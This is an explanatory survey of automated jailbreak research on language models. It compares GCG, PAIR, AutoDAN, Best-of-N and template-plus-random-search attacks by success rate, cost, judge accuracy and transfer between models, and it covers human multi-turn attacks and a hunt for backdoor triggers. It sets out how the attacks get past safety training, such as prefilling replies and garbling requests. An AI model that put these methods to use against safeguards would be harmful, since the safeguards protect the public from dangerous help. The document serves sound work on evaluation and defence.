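| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with a rewritten template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

Self-transfer also shortened the search, and most requests then took fewer than 200 rounds.

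With 50 requests, a success rate of 100 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 93 per cent. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4, the judge, gave the answer the top score of 10, and the researchers could restart a failed search up to ten times. Three other judges checked the results for ten of the models, and none gave a rate below 86 per cent.

With very long suffixes, models often began with "Sure" but then answered some unrelated request.

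### Adapting the attack to the model

Random search was impossible on Claude because Anthropic's service did not return token probabilities. But it let users write the beginning of Claude's answer, so the researchers supplied the agreeable opening. Combined with their template, this opening succeeded on every request for all the Claude models they tested.

The result for Claude 2.1 is doubtful. The reported success rate was 14 per cent with one attempt per request, 64 per cent with ten and 100 per cent with a hundred, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, wrongly counted several as successes. In one case, Claude had only copied out the outline it was supposed to fill in. A simple check for refusal phrases put the rate with a hundred attempts at 86 per cent.

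R2D2, an open model trained to resist GCG, is the best example of why the attack had to change. GCG succeeded on only 6 per cent of requests in earlier tests, and the standard template with random search and self-transfer reached 12 per cent. A different template, which showed the model an example of a compliant answer, succeeded on 90 per cent of requests by itself and on 100 per cent with random search. Without search, the same template succeeded on none of the requests to Llama 2 7B. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse requests followed by a strange suffix, and a prompt with a different structure avoided most of that protection.

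In security research, an adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no single method that worked well on every model, and they conclude that testing with even a large set of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. If the developer trained the model on similar attacks, its score may be a poor guide to how it handles different ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the argument to later defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which stronger adaptive attacks bypassed.

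Adaptive testing makes models hard to compare. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 both have a 100 per cent attack success rate in the table, although one template was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Llama 2 needed a search that started from earlier successes. The success rate also leaves out the time people spent rewriting templates. Fixed attacks are still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but a low success rate does not prove that a model is robust.

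The team used the same approach in a competition to find hidden triggers in five sabotaged versions of Llama 2. Each trigger was a short string that made its model answer any harmful request. Searching all 32,001 tokens was too inefficient, so the researchers compared the models' embedding tables and kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most between versions. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. The team then won the competition by running random search over the shortlists.

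### Evolving readable prompts

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had searched without gradients six months earlier, using readable text. It is a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. A language model first rewords a hand-written DAN prompt into many versions. The program scores each version, as GCG does, by how probable it makes an agreeable opening to the target model's reply. It keeps the best versions unchanged, swaps sentences among the others and rewords them again. It also tracks which words appear in high-scoring prompts and substitutes them for near-synonyms elsewhere.

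AutoDAN falls between search and automated prompting. A language model writes the new text, as in PAIR, but it never sees the target model's reply or works out why an attempt failed. The program keeps the versions that score better, as a search does.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each part of AutoDAN raised its success rate on Llama 2, using 520 AdvBench requests and counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The DAN prompt alone succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a plain instruction reached 27 per cent. Starting from the DAN prompt instead raised this to 42 per cent, so the automatic search still depended a good deal on a prompt that a user had written by hand. Having a language model do the rewording raised the rate to 56 per cent, and adding word substitutions raised it to 61 per cent. GCG reached 45 per cent in the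 same test.

These tests left out the protective system prompt that Meta supplied with Llama 2, and AutoDAN did poorly when a prompt of that kind was present. Andriushchenko's team kept Meta's prompt, so their 100 per cent success rate is more impressive.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The simplest brute-force attack appeared in December 2024, after the main period. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters, switched capitals and altered a few characters in each request, while keeping it readable. They sent the result to the target model, had GPT-4o judge the answer, and repeated the process with a newly altered copy until one succeeded or they reached 10,000 tries. The method does not use failed attempts to guide later ones and needs nothing from the target except its answers.

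The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. People reviewed every answer the judge had accepted and counted partial but relevant information as a success.

| Target model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
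| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

By comparison, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method also worked with spoken requests and requests written inside images, where it randomly changed features such as pitch or font.

After 500 tries, success rates on three leading models were between 3.5 and 22 times as high with garbled requests as with unaltered ones. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked. When they resent prompts that had already succeeded, the average success rate was between 15 and 46 per cent, depending on the model. Most of these prompts had therefore succeeded by chance, and garbling mainly made the model's behaviour more variable. This also explains why the attack still worked at temperature 0, where resending the same prompt achieves little.

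This method succeeded on only 5 per cent of requests against Cygnet, a model with extra defences from the security company Gray Swan. After Hughes and colleagues wrote a system prompt that made Cygnet answer in the same garbled style, the rate rose to 67 per cent.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

As with PAIR's parallel streams, if each of k tries succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

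1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1 per cent, 100 tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

For a whole set of requests, the result also depends on how vulnerability is spread among them. Consider three imaginary sets in which the average success rate per try is 1 per cent:

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
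| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If half the requests can never succeed, the overall success rate cannot pass 50 per cent, however many times the attacker tries. Testing each request once gives the same result for all three sets, so a low success rate per try is weak evidence of safety against a persistent attacker.

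More tries help to tell such sets apart, but they cannot prove that a request will never succeed. If 100 tries on one request all fail, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent, because a request with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row.

Real requests vary a great deal in difficulty. If all 159 requests had been equally easy on GPT-4o, a success rate of 49 per cent after 100 tries would have implied 99.9 per cent after 1,000, but Hughes and colleagues measured 74 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap. The chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. But the easy requests succeed early, and the average success rate then rises much more slowly because further gains depend on a small number of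 requests with tiny success rates per try.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. In their model, when the number of tries is large, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is roughly

c × N^(−α)

where c and α depend on how success rates vary between requests. Every tenfold increase in tries then multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. On GPT-4o, that share fell from 51 per cent after 100 tries to 26 per cent after 1,000 and 11 per cent after 10,000, so each step cut it by about half or slightly more.

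One method used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler approach, which applied the formula for independent tries to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no successes so far will never succeed.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, so a comparison based on single tries can misjudge which attack is the greater threat. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the success rates were 93 per cent for the random changes and 75 per cent for the suffix generator.

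In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent α is constant. In his model, α increases slowly with the number of tries, so predictions based on a fixed value would underestimate success in very long attacks. The GPT-4o figures weakly support this. His own evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added random noise to the models' embeddings instead of changing the text.

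The judge's false positives accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of harmless answers, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 63 per cent of requests after 100 tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate of 100 per cent for repeating unchanged requests when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50 per cent with a stricter judge and 42 per cent in an informal manual review. Even these lower figures suggest that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer to the same request later.

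### Limiting the number of tries

A provider can reduce the risk by lowering the success rate per try or by allowing fewer tries. When success is rare, the two are almost interchangeable. If the rate is 1 per cent, cutting an attacker's tries from 100 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63 to about 10 per cent. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent while still allowing 100 tries has nearly the same effect.

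Rate limits and account bans matter even when a model refuses almost everything. A rate limit that only slows down a patient attacker doesn't change their final odds of success. A ban after ten suspicious requests does more, but an attacker with ten accounts still gets 100 tries unless the provider can link them. Best-of-N should be fairly easy to notice, since the attacker sends hundreds of garbled copies of one request.

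Limits also have to account for attackers who combine methods. With garbling alone, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 tries to reach a 74 per cent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they also filled the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, they needed fewer than 300. Providers cannot impose any of these limits on models with public weights.

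## What each method costs and how often it succeeds

Chao and colleagues compared all three families of attack by testing PAIR against GCG and ten popular user templates from Jailbreak Chat, which represented hand-written attacks. They used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark from 2024 with ten requests in each of ten categories of harm, and judged the responses with Llama Guard.

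| Target model | PAIR | GCG | User templates, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | not possible | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | not possible | 3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | not possible | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | not possible | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | not possible | 17% |

GCG needs gradients, so it could run only on the two open models. The team was testing its own method and concedes that the templates are an imperfect comparison because it picked the ten most successful ones. But the average also understates how well templates work, because it covers one template used once, and a user whose first template fails can paste in the next.

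A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline without an attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent the same 100 requests to several models without any attack, at temperature 1. Vicuna gave at least one harmful answer to 58 per cent of them within 5 tries and to 98 per cent within 80. Luo and Han used a different judge, so these rates are not strictly comparable with PAIR's 88 per cent, but high success on Vicuna is weak evidence that any method works. PAIR's 48 per cent on GPT-4 is stronger evidence, since 80 tries without an attack produced harmful answers to only 11 per cent of requests on the later GPT-4o.

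### Queries, hours and dollars

On Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of 10 queries per success, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR took 34 seconds, used 366 megabytes of ordinary memory and cost 2.6 cents in fees. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and used 72 gigabytes of its memory. Chao and colleagues give no price for GCG, but at an assumed rental of $2 an hour it would cost about $3.60, roughly 140 times as much as PAIR.

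GCG uses 25,600 times as many queries as PAIR but takes only about 190 times as long, because a query is a different operation in each method. Each of GCG's 256,000 queries is one loss evaluation, for which the model never writes an answer. For each PAIR query, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model writes up to 150 tokens and the judge reads the result. Dividing the times by the counts gives about 25 milliseconds per query for GCG and 3.4 seconds for PAIR.

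PAIR's published query counts also leave out failed requests, each of which uses the full 90 queries. Including them raises the counts most for the models that resisted best.

| Target model | Queries per success, as published | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
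| Claude Instant 1.2 | 13.7 | about 2,900 |

PAIR succeeded on only three requests against Claude Instant, all of which happened to be quick. By the published measure, attacking Claude Instant therefore appears to take almost as little effort as attacking Vicuna.

GCG's cost per request falls if the attacker searches for a universal suffix. A search over 25 requests tests each candidate up to 25 times, so it would cost at most about $90 at the same assumed rental price. The suffix would become cheaper than running PAIR on each request after roughly 3,500 requests. Copying a published suffix costs almost nothing, as does copying a template from a forum.

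An appendix to the PAIR paper lists GCG at 5,120 queries per success, a fiftieth of the figure in the main test. The appendix covers 50 requests, so the lower figure may come from dividing one search's queries among all of them, although the paper doesn't explain it. The introduction's claim that PAIR is over 250 times as efficient as GCG seems to be based on this figure, since 5,120 divided by 20 is 256.

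These figures exclude the time people spent writing the templates and the example attacks in PAIR's instructions. For a single request, an hour of a person's time would cost far more than the computing in either automated method. Reusing a template spreads that cost over more requests, but only while the template still works. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After an update that February, every attack except PAIR became less successful.

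Templates also make each query longer, and services charge by the token. The three templates that Chu's team tested averaged more than 670 tokens, compared with about 15 for a plain question. Even so, Liu and colleagues paid only about a cent per query.

### Why GCG scored both 56 and 2 per cent on Llama 2

Five tests of GCG on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 produced very different success rates.

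| Requests | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from AdvBench, in the original tests | Stock refusal phrases | 56% |
| 50 from AdvBench, in the appendix to the PAIR paper | Not stated | 54% |
| 160 from JailbreakRadar | GPT-4 Turbo | 56% |
| 400 from HarmBench | A classifier trained for the purpose | 32.5% |
| 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 2% |

The requests used in the tests are part of the explanation. AdvBench is repetitive, with 24 requests about bombs. In JailbreakRadar, Llama 2 answered 31 per cent of the questions without any attack, and GCG raised that figure by only 25 percentage points.

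The system prompt probably matters too. Chao and colleagues kept Llama 2's default prompt, in which Meta tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. A suffix has to overcome that instruction as well as the model's training. AutoDAN had also performed poorly against such a prompt.

The judge explains only part of the gap. Llama Guard misses about half of successful jailbreaks, which might reduce a success rate of 56 per cent to 30 per cent, but not to 2 per cent. None of the teams changed one factor at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An attack success rate depends on the whole test setup, so readers need to know more than the attack and the model to interpret it.

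### How reliable the judges are

Chao and colleagues compared Llama Guard and five other automatic judges with human experts on the same examples. About half of the examples were jailbreaks, and the experts agreed with one another 95 per cent of the time. The last two columns below apply each judge's error rates to two imaginary attacks, one that truly works on 10 per cent of requests and one that works on 90 per cent.

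| Judge | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes missed | Score if the true rate is 10% | Score if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 7% | 24% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7% | 51% | 11% | 45% |
| Stock refusal phrases | 23% | 16% | 29% | 78% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 11% | 30% | 17% | 64% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 47% | 12% | 48% |
| BERT classifier | 4% | 74% | 6% | 24% |

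When the judge is a search for refusal phrases, the weak attack appears to succeed almost three times as often as it actually does. When the judge is Llama Guard, the strong attack appears to fail half the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo differed greatly as judges even with the same instructions, so a team that upgrades its judge can halve its measured success rates without changing the attack.

These error rates are rough because the sample contained only about 50 jailbreaks. Llama Guard's true miss rate could be from about 33 to 61 per cent. The rates also depend on how attacks fail, since an agreeable answer with no harmful content is much harder to classify than a one-line refusal.

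In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that another easily overlooked setting, the number of tokens the model may write, shifted success rates by up to 30 per cent when the judge looked for refusal phrases. If a model starts to comply and then refuses, a short limit can cut off the answer before the refusal. Teams used different limits, with 150 tokens in the PAIR tests, 512 in HarmBench and at least 2,048 in Luo and Han's tests.

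Mazeika's team also tested judges on unusual answers: refusals that turned into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many commonly used judges made mistakes on these. An automatic search keeps whatever the judge accepts, so it can exploit such mistakes without anyone intending it.

### Whether the answers are any use

Even a perfectly accurate judge may not measure whether an attacker got what they wanted. HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, so a harmful program that does not run still counts. Mazeika's team chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability. The exception is requests for copyrighted text, where the model has to reproduce the actual words.

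StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues, scores answers by how specific and convincing they are. This can reverse a ranking based on success rate alone. Suppose attack A gets past 80 per cent of refusals but degrades the model's answers so much that their average quality is 0.3, while attack B gets past 40 per cent with an average quality of 0.9. Multiplying the two figures gives A a score of 0.24 and B a score of 0.36, even though A succeeds twice as often.

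Some researchers call the lost ability a jailbreak tax. The attacker has to pay for more attempts or find out which parts of the answer are wrong. The tax seems to fall as models improve, since the stronger Claude model lost far less of its ability in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

HarmBench tested how often a Google search could replace a language model. One author took 20 random requests from each of three collections and searched for ten minutes per request. The search found answers to 50 per cent of the AdvBench requests and 55 per cent of those from MaliciousInstruct, a similar collection. Even an easy jailbreak saves an attacker little work on these. The search found no answers to HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with specific background material, such as a profile of the person a misleading email should persuade. Models were easier to attack on contextual requests than on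 ordinary ones.

### HarmBench

By February 2024, papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups, and Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to replace them with one. HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text and 110 with images. The first tests covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, with the same requests, answer length and judge throughout.

GCG has the highest published average success rate for text requests, but that average covers only the 19 open models on which the team ran it. The averages for PAIR and TAP also include closed models such as Claude 2, which resisted nearly every attack. The right-hand column shows each method's average over the same 19 open models.

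| Method | Published average | Average on the same 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| AutoDAN | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| TAP | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| PAIR | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| User templates | 27.3% | 34.0% |
| No attack | about 25% | about 29% |

Two-thirds of GCG's lead over TAP disappears, and the remaining gap is small compared with the differences between models. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 32.5 per cent of requests and TAP on 9.3 per cent. On R2D2, which Mazeika's team had trained to resist GCG, GCG succeeded on 5.5 per cent and TAP on 60.8 per cent. No method was best on every model, and every attack did poorly on at least one.

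User templates succeeded only slightly more often than plain requests, and on one version of GPT-4 they succeeded less often, at 11 per cent compared with about 21 per cent. The results for templates are averages, so we can infer little from them about the best template.

HarmBench was not wholly independent either, because Andy Zou and Zifan Wang helped create both it and GCG. Still, it reports lower success rates than the attacks' own papers do. TAP's paper reported 84 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo, while HarmBench found 36 per cent, using different requests and a different judge.

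### JailbreakRadar

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models in a comparison presented at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used 160 questions across 16 categories that companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. Methods that revise their prompts could make up to 50 changes per question, and GCG ran for 500 rounds.

The averages published in HarmBench don't all cover the same models, so the table adds each method's average over the five open models that every method could attack. The times are also for those five models.

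| Method | Published average | Same five open models | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 87% | 85% | 4.3 |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 4.4 |
| TAP | 65% | 57% | 5.3 |
| PAIR | 64% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Best of three user templates | 62% | 41% | almost none |
| GCG | 57% | 57% | 13.5 |
| No attack | 42% | 40% | almost none |

The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues ranks first and AutoDAN second. Both build on text that a person wrote. GCG and TAP tie on the five open models, with PAIR slightly behind, much as in HarmBench. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their agreement makes it fairly likely that GCG and TAP were about equally successful on open models of that period.

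The PAIR paper and JailbreakRadar report very different speed gaps between GCG and PAIR. GCG took about 190 times as long as PAIR in the PAIR paper, but less than three times as long in JailbreakRadar. The PAIR paper's tests used a larger version of Vicuna, which slows GCG down, and ran PAIR's conversations in parallel. JailbreakRadar's tests relied on outside services whose delays the team could not control, and the paper recommends using its times only as a rough guide. HarmBench gives a third figure for GCG, about 20 minutes per request on a small model. PAIR is faster in every test, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the set-up.

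The user template's results varied the most across models. It worked on 99 or 100 per cent of questions for Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but on none for Llama 3. An attacker who can choose the target may therefore need only a free template.

The 42 per cent baseline depends mostly on which questions were asked. Without an attack, the models answered 94 per cent of questions about concealing the use of AI but only 3 per cent of those about illegal activity. Averaged over all attacks, the rates were 67 per cent and 42 per cent respectively. Jailbreaks made the models less likely to answer questions they would have answered anyway, as Shen and colleagues had found with questions about lobbying. The overall averages therefore understate how much the attacks raised the answer rate on requests that models normally refuse.

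### People who can hold a conversation

Nearly all these tests gave the attacker a single message, but real users can reply. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues recruited people with professional experience of attacking models and let them send the target as many messages as they liked. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, working independently for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both accepted it.

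The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, each with a different extra defence. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, and counted a request as a successful jailbreak if any of the six worked on it.

| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (RR) | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
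| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| Training on outputs (DeRTa) | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not tested | 16.5 |

People's success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of the combined automated attacks. For Cygnet, whose weights are not public, the team could only cite its developers' own tests, in which every automated attack had failed. Cygnet had looked safer than RR in automated tests, but people broke it more often, so the automated results put the two defences in the wrong order.

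The human testers in the study had several turns, a choice of temperatures and up to three attempts by different people, while the automated attacks had to succeed with one message. The study therefore does not show that people write better prompts than machines do, and Li's team advises caution. The team left out the best-known automated attack that uses several turns because no code was available. Later experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, in which reasoning models held ten-turn conversations, suggest that machines can use the extra turns too.

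Successful jailbreaks by human testers were expensive. The times in the table leave out failures, as do PAIR's query counts. If each failed request took one 30-minute session, the testers spent 17 to 42 minutes per success, depending on the defence. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, each success cost about $8 to $21. The real figure is probably higher because several people worked on some of the requests.

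A second experiment shows how much time failed attempts can add. The same testers tried to recover biology knowledge that developers had attempted to erase from a model, a different defence from refusal. Their successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, but the team spent 240 hours in total and recovered answers to 22 of 43 questions, or one about every 11 hours. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so a specialist might have been faster.

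### Costs in 2025 and 2026

The attacks of 2023 have become much less effective, though some that need few resources still work. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks in 2026, giving each family of attacks a fixed number of tries per request. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), both run without extended reasoning.

| Attack | Tries per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
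|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 5 | 0% | 0–1% |
| GCG suffixes found on another model | 15 | 15% | 2% |
| TAP | 80 | 36% | 17% |
| Best template that disguises the request | 36 | 98% | 60% |
| Unaltered request | 80 | 11% | 9% |

Role-play did worse than asking plainly, which succeeded within five tries on 7 per cent of requests to one model and 5 per cent to the other. On Claude Sonnet 4, the GCG suffixes did no better than 15 plain tries, which succeeded on 5 per cent of requests. But a published template that hides the request inside another structure succeeded on most requests to both models, using at most 36 queries and no second model or gradients. Fixed hand-written text, the family of attacks that needs the fewest resources, therefore includes both the worst and the best methods in the table.

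Newer models have also been jailbroken through conversation. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns. The success rate reached 88 per cent on the weakest model, and no model resisted completely.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted under the same conditions. The $300 is an upper limit on the price of a reliable method, so it isn't comparable with PAIR's 2.6 cents for one answer from Vicuna. FAR.AI's estimate is more useful to a company deciding how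 much protection to buy, because it includes the cost of failed attempts.

Success rates still differ widely between developers, even for models released in the same week. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt, whether a single message or a conversation, gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, an attacker would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of success against the first model and about 12 against the second. In practice, the hardest requests would take far more.

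## Which attacks transfer to other models and which are easy to filter

GCG needs a model's weights, so in 2023 it could work against GPT-4 or Claude only if suffixes found on open models transferred to them. Attackers who use readable prompts can test them directly on a closed model, but they save effort if one prompt works on many models. Readability also affects how easily a company can filter out a prompt before the model answers it.

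### GCG suffixes on closed models

Zou and colleagues ran three searches for suffixes over the same 25 requests. Two used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third also used two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 requests to five closed models.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
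| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A plain instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

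The last row describes an attacker with several tries, up to 32 on PaLM 2 because the researchers drew eight answers for each prompt. A single suffix found on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, far below 86.6 per cent but much higher than the rate for plain requests.

The paper's text gives slightly different totals. The rates are 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 per cent for GPT-4 in one passage, and "up to 84%" for both in another. By any of these figures, the suffixes transferred well to GPT-3.5 and fairly well to GPT-4.

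Joining the suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and returned a request for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the search made a large difference on Claude Instant, though this comparison is based on one suffix. Almost no attacks worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Anthropic's chat interface accounted for some of this, because many requests there got no answer.

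### Vicuna's training data and overfitting

Research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues therefore guessed that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable to their suffixes because Vicuna, which was trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, was in effect a rough copy of it. If so, the low success rates on Claude 2 might be weak evidence of its robustness, and a suffix found on a copy of Claude might succeed much more often.

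The table only partly supports this guess. Suffixes found on Vicuna alone worked equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs. They also worked on nearly a third of requests to PaLM 2, a Google model. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal among models trained on similar text.

Among suffixes found on different open models, those found on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of closed models. This average doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude in particular, as the guess predicts.

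Longer searches could make transfer worse. In the run with four source models, the loss fell quickly during the first half of the search and then levelled off. Success on the closed models rose over the same period and then declined. Zou and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Early changes probably make agreement more likely in many models, while later ones exploit details of the four source models.

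The loss keeps falling slowly while transfer gets worse, so an attacker can't tell from the loss when to stop. To find the best point, the attacker would need to test suffixes on the target itself or on another model left out of the search. Zou's team chose the suffix with the lowest loss from each 500-round run, so its figures may understate what the same searches could have achieved.

### Whether readable prompts transfer better

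Chao and colleagues took the jailbreaks that had worked on one model and sent them to others.

| Jailbreaks developed on | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, with GCG | – | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna, with PAIR | – | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with PAIR | 71% | 65% | – | 44% | 2% | 0% |

PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88 of 100 requests and GCG on 56. Of those jailbreaks, 52 per cent of PAIR's and 57 per cent of GCG's transferred to GPT-3.5. GCG's rate is slightly higher, but PAIR's prompts transferred on more requests, about 46 compared with about 32. On GPT-4, the counts were about 24 for PAIR and 2 for GCG.

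The transfer test by Chao and colleagues put GCG at a disadvantage. They used suffixes from the last round of searches on Vicuna alone, whereas Zou and colleagues got their best results with several suffixes, one of which came from a search on four models. Chao's team also tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Zou's team had tested the March 2023 version and shared its results with OpenAI before publication, so OpenAI had had time to respond.

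Chao and colleagues attribute PAIR's advantage largely to the meaning of its prompts. They argue that developers train their models on similar data, so a persuasive story should exploit similar weaknesses in each. Chao and colleagues did not test this explanation, though it is plausible because a model with different tokens and weights can still understand the same story. Llama 2 and Claude had also learned from large amounts of ordinary text but were not vulnerable to these prompts, so the target's safety training evidently mattered more than anything it shared with Vicuna.

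In the JailbreakRadar comparison, Chu and colleagues transferred prompts from Vicuna to eight other models and found that readable prompts did not consistently transfer better. TAP and AutoDAN had average success rates of 54 and 55 per cent, but PAIR averaged 40 per cent, the same as making the request without a jailbreak. GCG averaged 35 per cent. COLD, a gradient-based search that produces natural-looking text, had the lowest average, at 32 per cent.

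The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines a hand-written template with random search, had the best average, 63 per cent, although its prompts end in an unreadable suffix. Chu and colleagues attribute this result to the template, which works on many models. Transfer may therefore depend on whether the prompt contains a generally effective trick, and readable text is only one way to deliver it.

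These averages understate transfer because the test included many questions that models answer even without an attack. For questions about illegal activity, the transferred attacks raised the average success rate from 3 to 26 per cent. On the three Llama models, though, the overall rate was lower with a transferred attack than without one.

### Two later studies of suffix transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes more systematically on 13 open models. They call suffixes that work across models "universal", though the usual term is "transferable". They repeated the search three times on each of Zou's combinations of source models, with 25 varied AdvBench requests. They measured how much adding the suffix raised the success rate, so requests that a model would have answered anyway did not count.

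Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco and to MPT, another open chat model. On average, the suffixes did not make attacks more successful on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma or on one version of Starling. Developers had trained these models on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate example answers were generally easier to attack, although one of them, OpenChat, also resisted.

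Meade and colleagues made 27 more suffixes on six better-protected models trained with comparisons, using the models alone or in pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. Suffixes did not carry over even between the two sizes of Llama 2. Three suffixes made for the larger model raised success on it by an average of only 4 percentage points.

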